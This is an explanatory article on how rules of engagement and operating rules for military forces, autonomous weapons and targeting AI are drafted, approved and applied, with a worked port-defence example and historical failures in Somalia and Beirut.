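# Who drafts operating rules for military AI and targeting systems

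## What operating rules are and what drafting them involves

Operating rules are written or coded instructions that limit how armed forces may use a weapon or a system that proposes targets. The best known are rules of engagement (ROE), orders from a military authority that set out the circumstances and limits under which its forces may use force. Other rules appear in policy directives, crew checklists and software settings. All of them are subject to the law of war, also called the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law.

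Until recently, the people who wrote these rules could count on other people to interpret them. The writer's job is changing because armed forces now also need rules for weapons that choose their own targets and for software that recommends targets.

### The layers, from treaty to software setting

Governments make the law of war by ratifying treaties and through long custom. The article *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* sets out the most relevant rules in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must aim only at military objectives (distinction). They must do everything feasible to verify a target and limit civilian harm (precautions). They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate (proportionality). An attack can be lawful even if the attacker knows it will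 kill civilians.

This layer changes very slowly. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but in March 2026 there was still no internationally agreed definition of them, according to the *Defense Primer* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, the US Congress's in-house research office.

National policy comes next. It sets out what a government lets its forces build and use within the law. The main American text on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The Deputy Secretary of Defense signed it in January 2023, just over ten years after the version it replaced. Policy can change faster when political leaders want it to. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono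 ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report.

Rules of engagement (ROE) for a particular mission change more often than standing ones. The United States keeps a standing set for all its forces, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005). The Secretary of Defense approves it, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs (the country's most senior officer) issues it, and the Joint Staff's operations directorate maintains it. The 2005 text was still the latest when the US Army's legal guide, the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), appeared. Commanders add to the rules for a particular mission by message as events unfold, and the handbook warns military lawyers that the ROE may be "quite fluid" in the first few days of an operation.

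Targeting doctrine describes how a force chooses what to hit. In the United States, the Chairman publishes the joint version. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, another copy of the Bloomberg report, dates the latest revision to April 2026 and the previous one to September 2024. A Joint Staff spokesperson called the work a "multi-year process". That is slow, but the standing ROE are revised much more slowly, so a layer's rank is a poor guide to how quickly it is revised. Outsiders also have difficulty following the changes because the newest public edition dates from 2018.

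Unit procedures are the tactics, techniques and checklists that crews follow. The military services write them for particular systems, and local commanders for particular places. They can appear within weeks. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed new guidance on drones near US bases, and Newsmax's *Pentagon Allows Drone Defense Beyond US Base Perimeters* (2026) reported that commanders then had 60 days to issue procedures for their own installations.

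The lowest-level rules are operating parameters, which are written in a form a machine can apply, such as an area boundary, a time limit or a class of target. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to finish its engagements within a timeframe and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and otherwise to stop or ask the operator. But the directive does not name an official who signs the boundary. Depending on the system, an operator may type it in shortly before launch, or an engineer may have fixed it in the software long before. An operator can change a typed-in boundary in minutes, but changing one fixed in the software requires new testing under the directive.

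### Stricter than the law, never looser

The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* gives ROE legal, political and operational purposes. The last two have little to do with legality, so ROE do more than summarise the law of war. A government may prohibit certain targets or weapons because it worries about world opinion or fears that the fighting will spread. A commander may hold back a weapon for tactical reasons. Units abroad on a training exercise may have orders to use force only in self-defence, simply to make clear that it is an exercise.

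Any of these considerations can lead a government to forbid its forces something the law allows, but none can let it authorize something the law prohibits. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a guide by four military lawyers for use by any country, states that ROE must never permit targeting that is inconsistent with the law of armed conflict. Commanders further down the chain may likewise tighten the rules they receive but may not exceed them.

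The law forbids excessive civilian harm, but a commander may go further and forbid any attack in which he can foresee any civilian harm, or any attack likely to kill children or more than a set number of people. He may also order his forces to disable a target they could lawfully destroy. Self-defence is usually exempt from these restrictions. American mission rules never take away a unit commander's right to defend the unit, though some other countries allow higher authorities to limit it.

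How far policy should restrict force beyond what the law requires is a matter of political argument. The New Republic's *Hegseth Makes Shocking Admission on How Iran Strikes Are Operating* reported that Hegseth promised "No stupid rules of engagement" at a March 2026 press conference on the war with Iran. A defence secretary can remove many of the policy limits, but not the legal ones.

The Nautilus Institute's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* explains that most governments keep their detailed ROE secret on the grounds that an enemy who knew the limits would exploit them. Public discussion therefore relies on handbooks, model rules and occasional leaks.

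### Drafting, checking, approving, applying

Making and using an operating rule takes four steps. Someone writes the rule, and someone else, usually a lawyer, checks it against the law and higher orders. A person with authority then signs it, and a soldier, pilot or machine applies it to each situation that arises. In the procedure that Cole and colleagues recommend, operations or planning staff usually write the rules with a legal adviser as their principal assistant, and national authorities approve them.

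The person named on a document often did not write it. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in 2012. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted it, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*.

This matters because the person who approves a rule may not foresee all the cases in which others will have to apply it. Suppose a staff officer drafts a rule for a checkpoint: soldiers may fire on a vehicle that fails to stop. The commander who signs it is thinking of a car bomb. But one driver might see the soldiers, take fright and turn back, and another might miss the signal in the dark and drive on. Whether the soldiers may fire on either of them depends on a few words in the rule that the commander may have had no reason to consider closely.

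| Soldiers may fire on a vehicle that... | Driver turns round and leaves | Driver never notices the warning |
|---|---|---|
| fails to stop | May fire | May fire |
| fails to stop after a warning | May fire, if someone gave a warning first | May fire |
| keeps approaching after a warning | May not fire | May fire |
| keeps approaching after a warning and shows hostile intent | May not fire | Depends on how the soldier reads the driver |

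(The table follows the wording alone. A soldier would still have to obey the law, and would keep any right of self-defence.)

The sentence leaves more to be decided. "Fire on" could mean shooting at the engine or at the driver. Cole and colleagues separate these, with one set of model rules for warning shots, another for disabling fire and others for deadly force. Many of their models contain the word "SPECIFY" in capitals where the drafter must fill in details, such as which instructions the driver has to obey or which persons the soldiers may protect. A "warning" at a well-built checkpoint might be a sign, a loudspeaker, a laser or a shot in the air. They define "hostile intent" as the threat of an imminent use of force. Ignoring a warning may be evidence of it, but they insist that no checklist can determine whether it exists.

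The rules don't spell all of this out because a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier has to remember them. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* tells drafters to avoid heavily qualified language and to write soldiers' pocket cards in short sentences with one idea in each. That is sound advice for people, who can supply the missing qualifications themselves.

When drafters leave an action out of the ROE, whether commanders may take it depends on the system. Under the Sanremo model, commanders must assume that they have no authority for it beyond self-defence. The American standing rules generally let commanders in the field use any available weapon or tactic unless someone higher up has restricted it.

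### Weapons that select targets, and software that suggests them

The Department of Defense sorts weapons by what is left for the operator to do. How clever the machinery is doesn't come into it.

An *autonomous weapon system* can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some of these weapons are decades old, such as anti-radiation missiles that home in on whatever enemy radar they detect.

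An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon also selects and engages targets on its own, but it is designed so that a person can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The close-in guns that many warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles fit this description when a crew member monitors them and can halt the firing.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of "fire and forget" guided missiles, which find their own way to a target that a person has picked. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a weapon sent to look for any tank of that model is autonomous.

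*Targeting AI* is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for people to approve, but doesn't fire on them. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to support commanders' decisions, including those about targeting. NDTV reported that a Pentagon official told Bloomberg the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The April doctrine also discusses future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

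These categories are American, and they have critics in the United States and abroad. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that they need an update, at a time when there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". They are still the most useful starting point because they are based on who selects the target, which largely determines how much the rules have to specify.

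### What changes when a machine applies the rule

The soldier at the checkpoint could see that the driver was elderly, or that the car was braking, just badly, so the rule didn't need to mention either. An armed machine in the soldier's place has only what somebody gave it in advance. Somebody must decide how slow counts as stopped, where the line is, how many seconds the driver gets after the warning, and how sure the software must be that the object is a vehicle at all (its confidence threshold). Whoever makes these choices decides the case of the driver who turns round, perhaps months earlier and without ever seeing him. The judgment a person would have used at the moment of firing has to go into the rule beforehand, or into the decision about where and when to switch the machine on.

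Some traditional ROE already come close to this form. In one of the model rules from Cole and colleagues, the drafter chooses how many of thirteen means of identification, or which combination, a force must use before it attacks. The list includes visual sighting, thermal imaging and the electronic signals that mark friendly aircraft. An engineer could turn a rule like that into code without much trouble, but "hostile intent" is much harder to code.

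Even a simple description of a target can cover the wrong objects. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives the example of an autonomous anti-tank weapon that searches for objects matching a tank's profile, which a civilian heavy-construction vehicle may also match. The article argues that this makes some uses of the weapon unlawful, but not the weapon itself. Whether a use is lawful depends on how many such vehicles are around, how important the enemy tanks are and what other weapons are available. This seems right as a reading of the law, but it leaves a lot to whoever chooses the area and hours in which the weapon may operate.

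The timing of a decision also matters legally, because courts judge it on the information reasonably available when the person made it, a principle that goes back to the trials after the Second World War. A person using a rifle makes that decision at the moment of firing, but the last human decision with an autonomous weapon may come at activation, when the information is older and less complete.

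Targeting AI shifts less of the judgment to software, since a person still approves each target. But the software has already used its criteria to rank some cases low or leave them out, and the approver may never see them.

Any of five groups might write these definitions. Lawyers, who in US forces are usually judge advocates, put legal limits and orders from higher command into words a force can follow. Commanders decide what the mission requires and how much risk to accept, and they answer for the rules issued in their name. Operators, the crews who use a system, write the procedures and checklists for handling it. Engineers turn written limits into code and choose the values the code needs. Suppliers, the companies that sell the weapon or the software, may set limits in the contract or build them into the product before any soldier uses it.

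## Drafting rules of engagement with commanders and legal advisers

Commanders and lawyers have a more established process for writing operating rules together than any other group that might write them. A staff works out what the mission requires and what the law and higher orders allow. Its operations officers and a legal adviser draft rules of engagement, and the commander asks higher headquarters for any authority the draft requires that the command doesn't have. Headquarters grants or refuses each request. Units then receive the approved rules and train on them, and the commander requests changes if the rules prove unsuitable.

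Outsiders can follow this procedure mainly through two documents, CJCSI 3121.01B and the Sanremo handbook. CJCSI 3121.01B is the 2005 instruction that contains the American standing rules. The Department of Defense (2023) released a heavily redacted copy after a freedom-of-information request. Cole and colleagues, from the British, Canadian, Australian and American forces, spent three years on the Sanremo handbook. They produced it largely because officers on international courses could not discuss their own countries' secret rules with each other. Both documents describe how drafting should work, so they don't show whether busy staffs follow that procedure.

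### Who holds the pen

On paper, the operations officer drafts the rules of engagement (ROE), which the American instruction describes as "an operational issue". During a crisis, the director for operations (J-3) is responsible for developing them. In slower planning for possible wars, the director for plans (J-5) takes a large part. The staff judge advocate, the commander's senior lawyer, works with both. A commander may also set up an ROE planning cell, which the J-3 runs with the lawyer's help.

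This arrangement exists because a rule has to fit a plan. For example, the operations officer knows that a patrol will be out of radio range for six hours, and the lawyer knows what the host government has agreed to. *Rules of Engagement*, the fifth chapter of the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, therefore expects lawyers to learn about weapons and planning, and operations officers to learn the law.

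According to the same chapter, commands often have the lawyer draft the request anyway, though the lawyer "cannot do it alone". This is understandable, because the lawyer usually knows the standing rules best, and a badly formatted request suggests to headquarters that the sender doesn't understand the process. But a lawyer who has written a draft is poorly placed to check it. The American procedure provides some protection, because a review team inside the command should look at the rules before the command sends the request.

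Cole and colleagues recommend much the same division of labour, but add policy advisers and specialists in land, sea, air, space or cyber operations to the cell. They also point out that countries differ over which staff drafts the ROE and whether ROE are lawful commands or guidance.

### What an American commander has to ask for

The American standing rules let commanders use most lawful weapons and tactics, so drafting rules for a new mission mostly means writing exceptions. The instruction lists these exceptions, called "supplemental measures", in numbered tables, and a measure's number determines who may approve it.

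| Measure | Who may put it in force | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| 001–099 | The President or the Secretary of Defense | Permits something that commanders may not otherwise do |
| 100–199 | A combatant commander (the head of a regional or functional command), unless the Secretary withholds the power | Permits something that commanders may not otherwise do |
| 200 and above | Subordinate commanders, unless someone higher withholds the power | Restricts something that commanders may otherwise do |

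Commanders ask higher authority when they want more freedom, but they can usually tighten the rules themselves. *Rules of Engagement* gives the example of a task force commander who receives rules with no restriction on unobserved indirect fire, meaning artillery or mortar fire that nobody is watching land. The commander can limit such fire by including a measure in the task force's own ROE message.

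A commander who restricts rules that the Secretary approved, however, must notify the Secretary, through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as soon as practicable. This makes sense if the worry is excessive caution as well as excessive force, since a Secretary who has approved a weapon would want to know that a general has forbidden troops to use it.

The censors removed nearly all the measures from the released tables, but they left some sample messages that show what a few of the numbers mean. In one, a task force commander asks for measure 110, authority to use riot control agents "to include cayenne pepper spray", because of crime around the force's facilities. Measure 110 falls in the combatant commanders' band, and the message is addressed to a combatant commander.

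Other samples concern a border conflict between the invented countries of Purple and Yellow. The combatant commander uses measure 257 to keep American ships 50 nautical miles off both coasts. Once the fighting dies down, the commander cancels that restriction and adds measures for watching and warning off the forces of a third country, Orange, which might restart the conflict. The messages also explain the policy behind the measures, which is to stay neutral and discourage Orange by all means short of armed force. A captain in a situation that no measure covers can then still work out what the commander wants.

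Only the Secretary of Defense may approve a department operation to intercept ships at sea. Only the President or the Secretary may authorise *collective self-defence*, the defence of designated foreign forces, foreign citizens or their property.

Most military work on US land and in US territorial waters follows a different set of rules, the standing rules for the use of force. These reverse the default, so a commander needs the Secretary's permission to use any weapon or tactic not already approved in the rules.

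### From the mission to a draft

The staff begins with the mission. It collects the standing rules, any rules for the region and any measures that headquarters has already approved for this operation. Then it looks for limits, which may come from domestic law, the UN Charter, a Security Council resolution, the host country's laws and agreements, or the rules of allied forces.

Cole and colleagues also ask whether the situation is an armed conflict and, if so, whether it is between states. The answer affects almost every rule that follows. In an armed conflict, forces may attack enemy fighters because of who they are. Outside one, deadly force is usually justified by what a person is doing. The same distinction applies to American commanders when a competent authority declares a force hostile. Troops may then engage its members without waiting for a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent,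 except those who are surrendering or out of the fight through wounds or sickness.

Next, the staff works out the rules that each possible plan would need and tests the plans in a wargame to find moments when someone in the field will need an authority that a higher headquarters normally keeps. Under the American procedure, when the staff compares the plans, it also considers what would happen to each if headquarters refused the rules. A plan that fails without the Secretary's permission is risky to choose, even if it looks good otherwise.

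*Rules of Engagement* lists things that should stay out of the draft, including strategy, tactics, weapon-safety procedures and long restatements of the law of war. For example, a line on the map that troops must not cross before noon belongs in the operation order. If it were in the ROE, a commander would have to change the rules on force to change a routine tactical detail.

Before asking for approval, the drafters compare the rules with each task in the mission statement to find any missing permissions. For example, the force may have to search ships but have no rule that allows it to board them.

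### Choosing from a menu

Drafters who use the Sanremo compendium also pick from numbered rules, but the full list is public. The compendium has fourteen groups covering subjects from self-defence to outer space, and each group contains one or more series on particular activities. A series offers lettered options, often running from a ban to a broad permission. Series 23, for example, lets a drafter prohibit warning shots (23A), allow them near specified people or objects (23B), allow them to enforce specified instructions (23C), or simply allow them (23D).

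Every set of rules of engagement must include entries on individual self-defence, unit self-defence, the protection of others, warnings and the carrying of weapons, even if an entry is a prohibition. A mission that goes beyond self-defence also needs a rule on using force to accomplish it. In an armed conflict, the drafter must add rules on military objectives and neutrals.

The drafter next consults suggested lists for the environment and the task, such as operations at sea or the evacuation of civilians. Cole and colleagues then want the drafter to read the rest of the compendium for other rules that might apply. If no existing rule fits, the drafter writes a new one under a spare number. Finally, the drafter decides which rules a higher commander should "retain", meaning that they are approved but don't take effect until that commander activates them.

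This takes more work than the American method, because a Sanremo force has no authority beyond self-defence unless its rules grant it. An American drafter who forgets a line may give the troops more freedom than their commander intended, while a drafter using the Sanremo method may leave them without an authority they need.

The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* was published in the US Naval War College's *International Law Studies*. Like the Sanremo handbook, it is a guide for national and multinational forces to use in training, exercises, war games and real operations.

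A menu saves time and gives officers from different countries a common vocabulary, but it reflects what its authors expected. The Sanremo compendium dates from 2009 and has series on satellites and computer attacks, but none on autonomous weapons. A drafter writing rules for these weapons could use series 31, on the means of identifying targets, but would have to write the remaining rules in their own words under spare numbers.

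### Requests and refusals

A Sanremo request has a fixed form: the commander's reasons for needing the rules, the rules to add, cancel and keep in force, and any remarks. The commander must also explain what will happen if headquarters refuses. Some countries put the request in the draft operation order, while American commanders normally send it separately.

*Rules of Engagement* advises American lawyers that a request for different rules has to persuade people at headquarters who believe they have already supplied the most suitable ones. A good reason might be that the unit has a mission nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Requests for measures reserved to the President or the Secretary should be rare.

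A request passes through each headquarters before it reaches the person who can approve it, and any headquarters may deny it, so the Secretary may never see a request that only the Secretary could grant. Lawyers at different levels are supposed to stay in touch so that they can help borderline requests win approval and drop hopeless ones. Sometimes the lawyer at a higher headquarters replies that the unit already has the authority it is requesting. These conversations probably give legal advisers more influence than their formal position as assistants suggests.

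Cole and colleagues work through a case in which a naval force is enforcing UN sanctions against a country called Alpha. Warships from neighbouring Bravo harass the force, and smugglers are using Bravo's territorial sea. The force's commander asks for a new rule allowing deadly force against anyone using force to interfere with the mission, and another allowing ships to enter Bravo's waters to disrupt the smuggling. Headquarters grants the first but refuses the second because the UN Secretary-General is pursuing a diplomatic solution. The smuggling continues because of a diplomatic question that neither the operations officer nor the lawyer on the spot could have settled.

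The commander then sends the ships an implementation message, which may add restrictions or withhold a rule that headquarters has granted. Each message repeats the complete set of rules in force, so a ship needs to keep only the latest one.

It also repeats their full wording, which is useful because a number can be wrong, as it is in the handbook's own sample. In the approval's opening paragraph, rule 20C "is authorised", but the commander had asked for 20D, and 20D is the rule that appears in full further down. Both permit deadly force, but 20C is for accomplishing the mission and 20D is for countering interference with it, so a captain with only the number would have the wrong rule. American messages also spell out their measures, although a measure's number and its meaning, each unclassified alone, are confidential when they appear together.

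### When several governments must approve

In a NATO operation, the member governments decide whether to approve a request for rules of engagement (ROE). Cole and colleagues list NATO, the UN, the European Union and the African Union among the organisations whose governing bodies may authorise ROE. NATO's governing body is the North Atlantic Council, on which every member government has a seat. The Council decides by consensus, so one government can block a rule by objecting to it.

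With this method, governments know what they have agreed to before their troops have to act on it. But it takes time, and governments may be tempted to settle for whatever the most cautious member will accept. Cole and colleagues warn against settling this way. They would rather have governments negotiate over their differences and tell each other about any they can't resolve.

Approval by the alliance doesn't override national law. Governments disagree about whether their troops may use deadly force to protect property or another country's citizens. In some countries, forces outside an armed conflict may use deadly force only in self-defence. American forces under a multinational commander follow that commander's mission rules only if the Secretary has ordered them to. If those rules seem to conflict with the American right of self-defence, the troops refer the question up the American chain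 of command and follow American rules until they receive an answer.

For this reason, a multinational headquarters may keep a table of what each contingent can do. One sample from Cole and colleagues covers four navies working together. Ships from nation D may fire warning shots and disabling shots. Nation A's ships may do both, but only with permission from higher authority. Nation B's may fire warning shots but not disabling ones, and nation C's may do neither. When a suspicious vessel appears, the commander has to consider the nearest ship's nationality as well as its weapons.

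### Cards, training and changes

As approved rules pass down the chain of command, each commander may add guidance or restrictions. The American procedure calls for classifying the rules at the lowest possible level so that the troops who must follow them can read them. A coalition may also need translations.

Most soldiers get their rules of engagement on a card. Cole and colleagues provide sample cards for self-defence, peace operations and armed conflict. Under all three, the soldier must give a warning if there is time, fire only aimed shots and use no more force than is necessary to stop the threat. Each card also includes the words to shout as a warning. The armed conflict card adds which enemy forces and objects the soldier may attack, and where. It also has a short code of conduct on the back, which includes a ban on taking war trophies.

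Old cards are a hazard once the rules change. *Rules of Engagement* suggests printing the new version on card of a different colour, then collecting and destroying the old ones. It also suggests dating every card. Even a current card has limited value in an emergency. A soldier with a car coming towards them won't take it out and read it, so they have to know the rules already.

The commander is responsible for training, and the lawyer helps write scenarios and answers questions. A squad might run a practice roadblock while role players approach calmly, become agitated and eventually start shooting. In another exercise, a role player tries to steal some ration packs. The soldier may use non-deadly force to stop the theft. If the thief then threatens the soldier's life, deadly force becomes lawful to protect the soldier, but not to protect the rations. This distinction is hard to explain on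 a card, and soldiers learn it much more easily by applying it under pressure.

If the rules prove unclear or unsuitable, a commander can ask for a change at any time, by the same route as the original request.

### An example: guarding a port against small boats

Suppose a frigate is beside an oil terminal in a friendly country's port, where two foreign tankers are loading. There is no armed conflict, but intelligence reports describe a group that packs motorboats with explosives. The host government has asked for the frigate's help and declared an exclusion zone that extends 1,000 metres from the terminal. Fishing boats work just outside it. The frigate's navy uses the Sanremo menu, and its national law allows it to protect foreign civilians.

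The operations officer wants a rule that the night watch can apply from a radar screen, and fills in the blanks of rule 57D:

> The crew may use force, up to and including deadly force, against any small craft that enters the zone without permission.

This is quick and clear, but it would also let the crew kill a fisherman who has drifted in with his radio off. The legal adviser objects that crossing a line is not an attack, and that declaring a zone doesn't make it one. Cole and colleagues also say that warning zones do not relieve commanders of their duties under international law.

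The lawyer has another complaint. The crew may already defend the frigate, but needs explicit authority to defend somebody else's tanker, and the draft runs the two together. The lawyer's correction reads:

> The crew may use force, including deadly force, against a craft that attacks or shows hostile intent towards the frigate or a tanker at the terminal. The crew must warn the craft first. The task force commander ashore must approve any use of deadly force to protect a tanker.

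The last sentence is understandable, since killing people in a foreign harbour to protect a foreign ship could cause a political crisis. The operations officer replies that a boat at 30 knots travels about 15.4 metres a second, or 1,000 metres in about 65 seconds.

| Time | Distance left | What the crew might be doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1,000 m | A lookout reports the boat |
| 15 seconds | 770 m | Warning it by radio and loudspeaker |
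| 30 seconds | 540 m | Firing warning shots |
| 45 seconds | 310 m | Deciding whether to fire at it |
| 65 seconds | 0 m | Too late |

(The distances follow from the boat's speed. The crew's timings are invented.)

Even this is generous, because a large bomb doesn't have to touch the hull. If the crew must stop the boat 200 metres out, they have 52 seconds. After the warnings, there isn't enough time left to reach a commander ashore, explain the situation and get a decision. The lawyer's unconditional duty to warn is also a problem, because the crew has less than 20 seconds if the boat comes out from behind a moored ship 300 metres away.

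Enlarging the zone to 2,000 metres would give the crew 130 seconds, but the host government refuses because the larger zone would close the channel to the fishing harbour.

The other solution is to separate two decisions that the lawyer's text had combined. Whether this navy should fire to protect foreign tankers at all is a political question, and a minister can answer it in an office a week beforehand. Whether a particular boat is attacking one is a question for somebody who can see the boat. The commander therefore asks for the authority in advance, and higher headquarters approves this text:

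> 1. The crew may use force, including deadly force, against a craft that attacks or shows hostile intent towards the frigate or a tanker at the terminal.
> 2. The crew must warn the craft first if time and circumstances permit. The crew may fire warning shots into clear water.
> 3. Entering the zone does not by itself show hostile intent. High speed, a steady course towards a protected ship and a failure to respond to warnings may together show it.
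> 4. The captain decides whether to fire. If the captain cannot respond at once, the officer of the watch decides. Neither needs further permission.

The approved text is harder to apply than the operations officer's line on the radar screen, because the officer of the watch has to judge a stranger's intentions in under a minute, at night, and may get it wrong. But it gives the fisherman a chance to turn round and doesn't leave the tanker's crew dependent on a telephone call.

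An American frigate would need a slightly different request. It could defend itself under the standing rules, but only the President or the Secretary can authorise it to defend the foreign tankers, because that would be collective self-defence. In an American port, its warning shots would also have to meet the conditions in the Department of Defense release. Certified personnel must fire them over water, with a rifle or crew-served weapon, along a clear line of fire and under the direction of a competent authority. They may fire them only if there is no other reasonable way to find out what the approaching boat intends without increasing the danger to the ship.

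The gunners' card can be much shorter than the approved text, since the gunners don't make the decision. They need to know whose order to wait for, where they may aim warning shots and when they may fire in their own defence. The officers of the watch need practice, preferably in drills where a friendly speedboat approaches at 30 knots.

A month later, the captain asks to add rule 56D, which permits a floating warning boom at a specified place. Teenagers on jet skis have twice come within 300 metres of the terminal, and the second time the officer of the watch was about to give the order to fire when they turned away. Under "consequences if not approved", the captain writes that the crew may end up shooting a child. The boom would probably send teenagers home, while an attacker would have to find a way past it, which would take time and make the intention plainer.

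## How rules of engagement drafting goes wrong

The crew at the oil terminal got usable rules because an operations officer and a lawyer argued over the draft, and because the captain asked for a change before anyone got hurt. Much of what goes wrong in real drafting comes from skipping that argument, and much of the rest happens after approval, as the rules are passed down to the people who have to use them.

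### The lawyer drafts alone

In the *Small Wars Journal* article *Rules of Engagement*, Kippen (2021) says one of his two frustrations as a NATO operations planner was that staffs on exercises constantly "palmed off" the ROE to the legal adviser. He points out that a lawyer doing the job alone would also have to be an expert in special operations and in joint fires, the combined use of artillery, aircraft and other weapons. He doubts that the average NATO planner will find such a lawyer.

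Martins (1994), in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*, had already made the same complaint about American staffs. Martins, himself an Army lawyer, cites a senior legal officer from the 1991 Gulf War who thought military lawyers needed more training in weapons and the combat arms.

A lawyer drafting the rules alone may know exactly what the force must not do but very little about its plan. The draft can be legally faultless and still omit a permission that the plan depends on.

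Kippen's remedy is to tie every rule to a planned action. In his example, the objective is freedom of action for international organisations in a country with an insurgency. The planners work backwards from it, asking what has to change (the insurgents must lose their own freedom of action), what effects would bring that about (deterring the insurgents is one) and what the force would have to do to produce those effects. They then list the rules that would authorise each action. Most plans put the actions in one annex and the ROE in another, which hides the connection. Kippen would like to see them together, partly so that a government objecting to a rule could see which part of the plan its objection would disable.

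A reviewer can make the same comparison with a sheet of paper. Suppose a force is protecting aid convoys in a landlocked country:

| Planned action | Rule in the draft | What the reviewer should suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Escort the convoys | Force to protect convoy staff | Nothing |
| Jam the insurgents' radios | None | The electronic warfare officer never saw the draft |
| None | Boarding merchant ships | Somebody copied the text |

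(The operation is invented.)

Kippen draws on his own experience, mostly of exercises, and gives no figures. Staffs may well take more care in real operations. But most of them learn the job in exercises, and he notes that exercises leave out the restrictions, or "caveats", that governments attach to real operations. Officers who have never worked with caveats may discover them at the last moment and have to rewrite the plan.

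### Somebody copies the last annex

Kippen was also frustrated by an exercise plan whose ROE annex looked familiar. He checked and found that the staff had pasted it from the previous exercise, which had a completely different scenario.

Reusing text isn't wrong in itself, and the Sanremo menu depends on it, but a copied annex looks finished even when it isn't. A lawyer has probably approved it before, the numbering is correct, and every rule in it may still be lawful, so a reviewer who checks only whether the text is legal will pass it.

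Place names from the wrong country are the obvious sign that rules of engagement were copied, but a careful copyist removes them. A better test is to ask the operations officer to explain the purpose of each of a few rules.

### The soldier can't use the text

Even carefully drafted rules may be useless to a soldier in combat. Martins argued that American land forces were treating ROE as legislation, as though leaders could create, interpret and enforce them the way governments do with laws. Citizens usually have time to find out what a law means, but a soldier deciding whether to shoot has to act at once, and in Martins's view falls back on whatever "repetitive or potent experiences have etched into their minds". The rules therefore have to shape soldiers' responses almost entirely before the shooting starts. If they fail to, soldiers may hesitate and die, or fire at people who were no threat.

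His main example of firing too readily comes from Somalia. On 14 February 1993, a platoon of American military police was searching a village for weapons when the platoon leader saw two men running through an abandoned compound and ordered a chase. He and a sergeant fired into the air. Specialist James Mowris followed one of the men into the bushes and fired what he later called a warning shot into the dirt. The shot killed the man, Osman Asir, who was unarmed. A court-martial convicted Mowris of negligent homicide, but the officer with authority over the case later set the conviction aside.

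The written rules ran to five typed pages and required soldiers to aim warning shots to avoid harming anyone. But the platoon leader testified that the briefings had been vague, and that if he didn't understand the rules, he was sure his soldiers didn't either. A sergeant could not remember any discussion of warning shots until after the killing. The court-martial panel criticised the chain of command for failing to state the rules clearly, and for using warning shots against people who were suspect only because they were running away.

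Martins wanted to replace the "legislative" model with a training model. Every soldier would learn a short set of standing rules on the use of force, and units would rehearse them in scenarios covering the full range of possible missions. Commanders would use a standard format to add rules for a particular operation. Lawyers would become trainers as well as advisers.

One objection is that habits from one mission may be wrong for the next. A soldier who has learned to react fast to any car near the gate may do the same in a relief operation, where nearly every driver is a civilian. Martins's supplementary rules are supposed to deal with this, but they are more text that soldiers have to absorb in a hurry.

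Training also can't supply authority. Even the best-drilled frigate crew would need permission to defend a foreign tanker. Martins's remedy addresses the soldier's own decision to fire, so it can supplement good drafting but can't replace it.

Training also makes soldiers follow their rules more reliably, which helps only if the rules are good. In the late 1990s, someone died on the US–Mexico border while US marines were supporting a drug enforcement operation. *Critical Mission* (Belcher, 2005), a student paper at the Canadian Forces College, treats the incident as a success for ROE because the marines' rules and the way they used them stood up to public scrutiny. A reviewer might still ask whether different rules would have prevented the death.

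Martins's evidence is a set of cases, each with several causes, and he doesn't compare units that trained his way with units that didn't. He also relies on S. L. A. Marshall, who reported that most of the Second World War infantrymen he interviewed never fired their weapons, though Martins acknowledges that later researchers had challenged the data. His argument is still persuasive for decisions that take two seconds, but it is weaker for an artillery request, where a staff has at least a few minutes and can look things up.

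A reviewer has to ask several soldiers, separately, what they would do about a man who runs away, because reading the draft won't reveal whether they interpret it differently. If their answers differ, adding another paragraph to the annex is unlikely to help.

### The sentries have several sets of instructions

In 1983, US marines were in Beirut as part of a multinational peacekeeping force. Early on 23 October, a truck circled the car park outside their airport compound, broke through a wire barrier and headed for a little-used gate. One sentry loaded a magazine and chambered a round, but didn't fire. The truck reached the headquarters building and exploded, killing 241 marines and sailors.

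Martins reconstructs the instructions in force that morning from later histories and the report of the Department of Defense commission that investigated the attack.

| Instruction | What it required |
|---|---|
| White Card, carried at the airport | Keep a loaded magazine in the weapon, with no round in the chamber; chamber one only on an officer's order or in immediate self-defence |
| Alert Condition II, supposedly in force at the compound | Treat an attack as probable; double the sentries, issue anti-tank rockets and search every civilian vehicle that enters |
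| Commander's decision on interior posts | Keep magazines out of weapons, to avoid accidental shots that might injure civilians |
| Blue Card, carried only at the US embassy | Treat any attempt to break through the perimeter fence as a hostile act |

Each of these rules had a sensible purpose. After a truck bomb killed 17 Americans at the embassy in April, the guards there received a card that covered vehicles, but the marines at the airport kept the old one. They were on high alert with empty rifles, although their card required a loaded magazine. They also had to decide for themselves whether a speeding truck was an attack. The commission concluded that the rules had conditioned them to respond less aggressively to unusual vehicles than the marines at the embassy.

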